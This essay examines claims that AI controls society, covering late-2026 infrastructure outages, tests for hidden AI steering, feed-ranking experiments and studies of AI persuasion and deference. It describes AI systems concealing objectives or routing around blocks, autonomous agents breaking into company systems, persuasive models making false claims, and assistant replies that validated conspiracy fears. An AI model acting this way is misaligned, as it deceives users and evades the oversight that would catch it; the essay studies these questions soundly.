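The FAA took almost three weeks to settle on an explanation. On 14 November, before investigators had identified the faulty equipment, its head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (IBTimes UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, 2026). Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected to early denials of this kind, asking the Los Angeles Times how an organisation that doesn't know the cause can know it wasn't an attack. Such denials are weak evidence, because an organisation would probably issue them whether or not they were true.

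Bedford gave more detail in his testimony to Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new communications device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre-optic line kept the device from configuring itself. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying that the technician "ultimately forced it through". This flooded a backup copper line with signals, which spread through the network. The FAA had earlier counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

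The companies dispute who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the device's maker, says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unneeded broadcasting feature switched on, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that technicians had misconfigured the router, and he conceded that the FAA should have supervised the work better, as CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper than what was blamed* reports. The root-cause analysis was still preliminary, but none of the parties blamed AI, even though doing so would have suited them all.

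Air traffic control has also failed in similar ways before. Hanson notes that investigators traced a 2009 outage, which delayed 820 flights, to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris. A nationwide halt in 2023 led to fears of a cyberattack, but contract workers had deleted critical files by mistake, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Because ordinary failures have caused similar events before, they can explain this one without AI.

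Microsoft gave the fullest account. In July 2026 it had begun to install a code change on the gateway servers that connect users to its services. The change contained a defect that could make servers stop responding under heavy load. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), nobody noticed for more than three months because the company's tests used different traffic and mostly older machines, while the defect was worst on newer ones. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams moved to the affected servers. Nearly 14% of their capacity was already out of service, and then the North American working day brought peak demand. Microsoft says in its final *Post Incident Report* (2026) that these conditions together would have been harmless without the defect.

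Automatic software then made the outage worse. When a server stopped responding, the traffic manager sent its work to healthy servers and overloaded them too, until more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped. The traffic manager acted without waiting for a person, and its objective was to keep requests flowing. It failed because conditions had changed, so it lacked control even over the servers it was managing. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

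JPMorgan said less, and outsiders can check very little of what it said. It blamed a software bug in hardware at its own site and denied that the problem was "cyber-related".

### Hurried patching

A more plausible role for AI emerged within days. The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and NSA officials had told Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix security flaws that AI had found. AI models can now find many software flaws, and organisations hurry to fix them before an attacker with a similar model gets in. An unnamed congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed to handle. According to The Insider's Russian summary, *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости*, the newspaper's account rests on three people who knew what the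 participants had said in closed sessions.

Some officials said similar things in public. Senator Mark Warner spoke of "enormous pressure" to patch. Phillips (2026), in *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the repairs at JPMorgan to a vaccine, which may leave the arm sore for a day. These remarks are better evidence than Mullin's because they describe a known practice and come from several people who could ask the organisations concerned.

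But the patching account doesn't fit the two largest failures well. Microsoft's defect dated from July, and L3Harris was replacing old copper connections in El Dorado. The account may fit the NSA, which spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance", or Apple, which blamed an update that it didn't describe. Bessent's remark connects patching to JPMorgan, but the bank itself mentioned only a bug. Hurried patching quite possibly caused some of the outages but not others.

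The headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* goes further than the article's text. In the article, which covers the Washington Sun's report, Tangermann (2026) writes that organisations overwhelmed their own systems with updates meant to keep out AI-assisted attackers.

Some commentators thought there had been too many failures for coincidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" in the Los Angeles Times. Whether it is depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they occur independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance that at least one week in a year has six or more is about 3%. At two a week, it is about 58%. Journalists also tend to include smaller failures once a story is running. Protos, for example, counts a government weather website that was unavailable for about an hour. CityNews suggests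 that everything may not have broken "at once". If coincidence were ruled out, the next explanation to consider would be a shared cause, such as a common supplier or the rush to patch. Marlin himself suggested a common vendor, update or dependency.

### Five causal claims and no case of control

People who say that "AI caused the outages" may mean quite different things.

| Causal claim | Support by early December 2026 | Who would have been steering, and towards what |
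| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that repairs itself overwhelmed old systems | An unnamed contact's theory | The AI, towards working code, unsuccessfully |
| SMART overloaded the FAA's network | Timing alone; officials and the developer deny it | Nobody |
| Hackers attacked with AI | Officials saw no sign of an attack | The hackers, towards disruption or money |
| People rushed to patch flaws that AI had found | Unnamed sources and remarks by officials | The organisations, towards safer software |
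| Ordinary defects and mistakes | Detailed accounts from Microsoft and the FAA, a short one from JPMorgan | Nobody |

None of these would be a case of AI controlling society, even if it were true. Mullin's contact described programs that broke software while trying to fix it, which is a failure of control. If SMART had flooded the network, that would have been an accident with a planning tool. Hackers do use AI, and in the same week the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned groups were automating break-ins with a platform called ARTEX, but the people choosing the targets would be exercising the power. An AI agent that attacked on its own initiative would be harder to dismiss. Such agents did break into other companies' systems earlier in 2026, but nobody has shown that any of them contributed to these outages.

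Hurried patching could be a case of decisive influence. If AI had not found the flaws, an organisation might not have rushed out an update, and its service might have stayed up. But managers decided what to patch and how quickly, and they could have tested for longer.

The FAA failure included a rough version of the steering test. L3Harris blocked the two places where inconsistent data had appeared, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised. A system that was trying to keep aircraft on the ground would have looked for another way in. If the flood had resumed from a third site, and from a fourth after engineers blocked the third, ordinary failure would have become much less likely. That might have come closer to the 50%-against-1% sign, although a human attacker would still have been a serious alternative explanation.

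### Hidden control

The hardest version of the claim to assess is that AI systems hold hidden control by shaping what people want so well that nobody objects. On this view, people's contentment shows how well the control works. Lukes's account of power allows for something like this kind of control.

The usual objection is that nobody could show such a claim to be false, because its defenders can treat protest as resistance to power and silence as an effect of power. The political scientist Nelson Polsby had raised a version of this objection against earlier writers. He complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with the analyst.

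Arithmetic supports part of the objection. Suppose that 95% of people are content in a society under hidden control and 90% in a free one. Meeting a contented person is then slight evidence for hidden control, but meeting a discontented person is stronger evidence against it, because discontent is twice as common in the free society. Contentment and discontent therefore can't both be evidence for the same version of the claim. People who cite surveys in which the public feels powerless, and then cite the public's contentment as proof of manipulation, are treating both as evidence for it.

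Lukes replied that anyone making a claim about power must say what people would otherwise have wanted, and give grounds for saying so. Open disagreement provides those grounds, but when there is none, the researcher has to look elsewhere. His main example came from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against it in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue from coming up, without the company having to do much. Lukes thought it safe to assume that the people of Gary would rather not be poisoned. He also recommended watching what people do when power over them weakens. If members of low castes leave a religion that ranks them as inferior as soon as they can, their earlier silence probably didn't mean they agreed.

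This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the theory is untestable, but it doesn't make the tests easy. Gary differed from East Chicago in other ways, and its residents may have cared about clean air and still put their jobs first. With AI, the baseline is harder to establish. It's safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, but it isn't clear what a person would have wanted to watch this evening if ranking software had never existed. Someone who gives up a feed for television has exchanged one influence for another. If people's wants changed after they left a feed, that would show that the feed had influenced them, but not that the influence had an aim or whose aim it was.

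Hidden control should still leave traces that don't depend on anyone's complaints. A price-fixing cartel is a useful comparison. Its customers may notice nothing, but prices stay high when costs fall, members punish anyone who undercuts them, and somebody has to keep records. If AI systems were secretly steering society, investigators could look for similar things:

- logs, code or internal messages in which an objective appears that the operators did not choose or disclose;
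- outcomes that return after someone blocks them, by a route that the system had not used before;
- differences between places or periods with and without the system, all in the direction of the same objective;
- computing power, money or access permissions that nobody at the company can account for.

The first three kinds of evidence would be really persuasive only together, since a dishonest owner could produce any one of them. The last could also reveal a system that, like Pettit's kind master, is able to interfere but doesn't, because it would need access to be able to.

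A defender can answer that the systems hide these traces as well. Suppose the original 1% consists of 0.9% for control that leaves traces and 0.1% for control that leaves none. Suppose also that a thorough search would find the traces nine times out of ten if they existed, and would never report them by mistake. If the search finds nothing, the first version falls to about 0.09% and the second stays at about 0.1%. The whole claim falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and more than half of that belongs to the version nobody can test. That may be why people who hold on to the claim through several failed searches so often end up arguing that the concealment is perfect. No observation can count for or against that version relative to a world without hidden control, because the two would look exactly the same.

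## What social media feeds do to opinions and votes

The effect premise is easiest to test on feeds, because researchers can change the feed for some users and compare them with users whose feed stays the same. They have done this on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Bluesky and X (formerly Twitter). Most of the effects were small, and some of the largest experiments found no measurable effect on political opinions.

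Many critics of the platforms expected larger effects. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, argues that companies such as Google and Facebook make money by predicting behaviour and selling the predictions to advertisers. In her account, predictions are most reliable when the company can help them come true, so the companies moved from watching people to changing their behaviour. She regards Facebook's early experiments on its users as trials of this power.

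The writer and activist Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes the platforms' own sales talk. A company that sells advertising has a strong incentive to tell customers that it can change minds. Doctorow thinks much of what looks like persuasion is simpler, such as finding people who already want a product, lying to them, or being the only place where they look for answers. An advertiser who shows fridge ads to people who just searched for fridges will sell some without making anyone want one. Doctorow thinks the companies' power comes mainly from monopoly. Neither writer claims that the software has aims of its own. They disagree about how much it can change people, which experiments can measure.

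### Turnout, moods and search results

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million users, showing most of them a message encouraging them to vote and withholding it from a random few. Robert Bond and colleagues, who published the results in 2012, matched 6 million of the users to public voting records. They estimated that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a close friend had received it.

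Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. This time the message was a banner with a link to polling places, a button for telling friends "I voted", and the names of friends who had already pressed it. Some users also saw stories in their feed about friends who had voted. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both the banner and the feed stories and 73.91% among people assigned to neither, a gap that could be due to chance. After the researchers accounted for who had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44), or about one extra voter for every 400 people. They estimated that the messages produced 90,000 votes directly and another 180,000 among close friends.

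Both experiments used randomly chosen recipients, so neither favoured a party, but a platform could show such a message to one side only. Suppose each candidate has half the electorate's support and turnout is 74% on both sides. Raising one side's turnout by 0.24 points would give its candidate a lead of about 0.16% of the votes cast. If the effect on friends is real and all the friends support that candidate too, the lead grows to about half a percent. A lead of that size would have been far more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, but it would not change most elections.

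The emotional contagion study, which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published in 2014, caused a much bigger scandal, though the effect it found was much smaller. For one week in 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from nearly 700,000 users without telling them. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt, so the change may partly reflect imitation rather than mood.

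Experiments on search rankings found much larger effects. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about candidates through a mock search engine that put pages favourable to one of them at the top. Biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and many participants did not notice the bias. The 20% is a relative increase, so if 50 people in 100 favoured a candidate beforehand, 60 would afterwards. But several of the experiments asked Americans to choose between two Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about. Voters in a real campaign have heard about the candidates from other people and from television, and they can search more than once.

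Stated intentions are also a poor substitute for votes. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* reports an experiment with a simulated Facebook, in which some participants saw reminders to vote in an upcoming special election. The number who had heard of the election rose from 55 to 131 out of 267, so the reminders did inform people. But the number who said they would vote also rose in the control group, from 146 to 156.

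### The 2020 election studies

For the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of much longer experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a chronological feed, newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one from 24 September to 23 December. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and affective polarization did not detectably change. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's.

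In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the idea that feeds trap people in echo chambers. Over the same three months, they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 Facebook users. On a typical day, 143 of the 267 items seen by someone in the control group came from like-minded sources, compared with 92 of 255 in the treatment group.

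This did not measurably change any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including polarization, views of the candidates and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. In a line of 100 people ordered by opinion, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle to about 55th place.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several reasons for the result. Political content makes up only about 7% of what the typical user sees on Facebook, and people also get information from television and friends. Opinions may be especially hard to change in the middle of a bitter election. For ethical reasons, the experiment only reduced like-minded content, so it could not measure the effect of increasing it.

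Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the control group's feed during the chronological-feed study. This was a problem for the study's comparison, and Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the period after election day.

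Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 such items, a ranked feed of the same length had about 59. Undoing the 24% reduction from the emergency changes raises that to about 78, so Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but 22% less rather than 41%. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment.

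It is hard to establish how much of the experiment the measures covered. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) uses a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write, to describe twelve of the 63 changes. On 30 November, Facebook stopped demoting posts that matched keywords for voter-fraud claims, and in early December it stopped demoting probable hate speech and incitement. The control group's feed therefore changed more than once during the experiment. According to Jackson, the researchers who ran the experiment stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results.

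The criticism matters more for the chronological-feed study, where the emergency changes applied only to the ranked feed. An ordinary ranked feed might have affected attitudes in ways that this cleaner one did not. In the echo-chamber study, both groups had a ranked feed with the same emergency changes, so the comparison between them still holds, at least for Facebook in that unusual autumn.

### Reranking posts about politics

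A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed just one kind of content, without X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed before it appeared. A large language model then checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. If a post expressed at least four of them, the extension could move it. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

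The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days, then spent the next seven moving hostile posts down for some participants and inserting extra ones for others. Each treatment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. Participants rated their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group did. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, with the first running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Still, the effects reassuringly point in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts cool people's feelings. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no change in their experience on X, so few can have been giving the answers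 they thought the researchers wanted. By the researchers' comparison, the effect is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. But the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted another week. Changes in anger and sadness found by surveys inside the feed had disappeared by the final survey.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension for much longer. Their 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers between September 2024 and February 2025. One group kept the normal feeds, and each of the others got one of five alternative rankings on all three platforms. One ranking replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and another added news from reliable outlets across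 the political spectrum.

On average across the five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own side and towards the other side shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A shift of 1.5 degrees after months of use is small, but a platform could probably make stronger changes, since the extension did not work on phones.

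Feeds may also affect what people believe about each other. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used one of three custom feeds on Bluesky for eight weeks. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could write the ranking software themselves. One feed favoured posts likely to attract engagement, one was chronological, and one was designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, people with the engagement feed overestimated how much partisans dislike each other. This mistake could matter politically even if people's own opinions stay the same, for instance by making compromise look hopeless.

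All these experiments used rankings that researchers had designed, so they did not test the platforms' own rankings. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more emotionally charged and hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have. If such posts make people feel colder towards the other side, the ranking should increase polarization. A direct test on X found no such increase, but it did find a change in opinions.

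### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from 2023, when X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, chosen at random. The main sample was 4,965 people, about three-quarters of whom had started on the ranked feed, which was the default.

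This was in effect two experiments, one on people who had been using the chronological feed and one on people who had been using the algorithmically ranked feed. In each, some people kept their feed and others were switched to the other one. The table gives the averages afterwards, in percent.

| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, algorithm switched on | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, algorithm switched off |
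| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Does not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions 5 to 7 points in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no detectable effect, even though that part of the experiment was about three times as large and so had a better chance of detecting one. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how polarized they were.

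The most likely explanation is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed (27% against 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%), and it boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. After the algorithm was turned on, people began to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. By the end of the study, a chronological feed would have shown these participants 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see much of the content it had introduced.

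The experiment didn't directly test whether switching the algorithm off undoes the effect of switching it on, because nobody did both. The people who switched off were long-standing users of the ranked feed, and they may differ from people who had chosen a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues found that the asymmetry remained after they adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. The table slightly supports their explanation. After seven weeks, people newly on the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been on it all along, as one would expect if it had already changed the second group before the study began.

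This could also explain why the 2020 studies found so little, since they took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. Switching on X's algorithm had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of political attitudes. The echo-chamber study could rule out an effect of about that size for Facebook, so a failure to detect small effects doesn't fully explain the difference. But X in 2023 was more political than Facebook in 2020, and no one has run the switching-on experiment on Facebook. In the earlier research that Gauthier and colleagues review, people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarized. Leaving it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce votes for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

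On the evidence so far, Zuboff is right that a feed can change users' political opinions without their noticing, and Doctorow is right that the effect is small. Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed changed the answers of about one person in twenty, mostly Republicans and independents, who were already more open to the message. We would expect a company that could reliably modify behaviour to change more people's answers than that.

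### What experiments on individual users miss

The longest of these experiments lasted six months. Many users have had ranked feeds for more than a decade, and some have never used anything else. Small effects might accumulate, or people might get used to a feed and stop responding. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture the effects of earlier or many years' use, although they found no sign that the results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook.

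Experiments also leave out anything that affects the treatment and control groups equally. Suppose a ranking system rewards angry headlines, so newspapers write angrier ones, and reading them makes everyone 5 degrees colder towards the other party. People with a chronological feed read the same newspapers, so researchers who compare them with users of the ranked feed will find no difference, although the ranking has made both groups colder. Politicians may adapt to ranking in the same way, by saying in speeches what does well online. Stray and colleagues think the incentives for content producers could matter even more than the effects they were able to measure.

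The 2012 voting experiment had this problem. About 98% of users were assigned to see the banner, so nearly everyone in the control group had close friends who were also assigned to see it. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore misses almost all of the effect that passes between friends. The researchers could estimate that effect only by comparing people with different numbers of friends in the banner group. They estimated that it was twice as large as the direct effect.

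Changing the feed for everyone at once could make an effect larger or smaller. Stray and colleagues expect people with less hostile feeds to post less hostile things, which would improve their friends' feeds too. But a party whose posts lose visibility on one platform can buy advertisements or move its campaign to another. Models are one way to study the whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how reposting would change if all the users in a network had a chronological feed. On average, they would engage less and spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. But engagement would rise in about a third of the months studied, so the result of a short experiment might depend on when it took place.

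A better test would assign whole communities to different feeds. A platform could switch ranking off in some randomly chosen cities for two years, then compare elections, local newspapers and candidates' speeches as well as survey answers. Friendships cross city boundaries, so the separation would be imperfect, and with only a few dozen cities the result would be much less precise than one from 20,000 individuals. The test would also need the platform's consent or a law requiring it. Until someone runs such a test, a finding of "no effect" from an experiment on individuals means that changing one person's feed for a few months made no measurable difference to that person. It doesn't show how a society without ranked feeds would differ from this one.

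### What steering would look like

Even a large effect would not show that a feed is steering opinions towards a target. X's ranking may favour conservative activists because somebody wants users to be more conservative, or because those activists' posts attract more replies. The timing doesn't settle which explanation is right. The experiment ended almost a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. Audits of feed content have the same limitation. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, trained fake accounts on Democratic or Republican videos in 323 experiments and found that TikTok's recommendations were skewed differently for the two parties. A political target could produce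 that skew, but so could a difference in how long viewers watch each party's videos.

To find out whether a feed is steering users' opinions, researchers would have to interfere with it. They could hide conservative activists' posts from a random group of X users for several months and record what the ranking software showed instead. Software designed only to maximize engagement would replace the posts with whatever those users click on, such as football or cats. If the software were steering users toward conservative opinions, it would show them conservative material from other kinds of account, even when football would get more clicks, and their opinions would return to what they were before the posts were hidden.

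A second group should get enough extra conservative posts to push its opinions past the supposed target. If the software was keeping users' opinions at a target level, it would then start showing this group fewer such posts. That would be stronger evidence than the first result, because software designed only to increase engagement would keep showing posts that people were clicking on. Researchers would still need separate evidence to tell whether the target came from the software or its owner.

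None of the experiments above included such a test. The echo-chamber study came closest, since it reduced like-minded content for three months. Facebook's ranking did not gradually restore that content, though a technical fault interfered with the reduction for two days. This is only weak evidence against steering, because Facebook's own engineers had built the reduction into the ranking. The only counteracting effect came from users, who clicked and commented at a higher rate on the like-minded posts they still saw.

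## Persuasion by and deference to AI assistants

An AI assistant may affect people in ways that a feed can't, because it writes a new reply for each user and can answer that user's objections, while a feed can only rearrange what other people have posted. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city. If its arguments change her mind, it has persuaded her. If she asks it to choose and accepts the answer without weighing the reasons, she has deferred to it, and she may not have had an opinion for it to change. If she does this for a year and then finds that she can't make such decisions alone, she depends on it.

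Persuasion, deference and dependence each bear on a different premise of the full claim that AI has already taken control of society. Persuasion affects what people believe. Someone who defers to an assistant's judgment is unlikely to override its answer, and someone who depends on an assistant will find it hard to do without it. Researchers know far more about persuasion than about dependence.

### Persuasion in paid conversations

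*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. On average, participants moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

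In these experiments, giving a model information about the participant's attitudes and background, a method of persuasion many people fear, added less than half a point to the shift in opinion. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. But many of the facts were wrong. When told to supply facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to invent information made more false claims without changing more minds. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

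*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people, some of whom persuade for a living. Participants chatted by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The table shows the shift in opinion relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
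| --- | --- |
| Ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters were well placed to win. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

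The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was false.

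In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

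Persuasion is probably also easier in a paid experiment than in ordinary life. The participants had agreed to discuss a topic with a stranger, and the typical political conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, which is longer than most voters would give a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point, and add that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but the experiments can't show how many voters reply or how many stay for 14 minutes.

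### Taking an answer as one's own

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone gives a tool a limited task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used an adapted version of a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot whose hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

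According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people without access to a chatbot got about 46% of answers right in the first experiment. People with access got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and immediately telling them whether they were right weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it.

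Following the chatbot may have been reasonable. If it is right with probability *p*, and people behave as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is 0.71*p* + 0.31(1 − *p*). This exceeds 0.46, their accuracy without the chatbot, whenever *p* is above 0.375. On questions as tricky as these, a chatbot that was right only four times in ten would still have helped slightly on average. But people can't tell which answers to reject, so someone who controlled the chatbot's errors could choose which questions to mislead them on.

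*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit that they didn't know something, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would almost always be wrong, so the effect may differ in size with an AI that is usually right.

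### Disempowerment in real conversations

Unlike quiz questions, many of the judgments people hand to assistants have no correct answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors worked. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

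Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. Or, short of time, she might send a public comment the assistant drafted for her that doesn't express her view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, since someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS.

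A transcript seldom reveals what a user truly values, so the researchers measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's own summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

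| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude told users that strangers really were conspiring against them, or called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave. It also wrote romantic messages for people who came back after each reply to ask what to send next. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, the most common subject.

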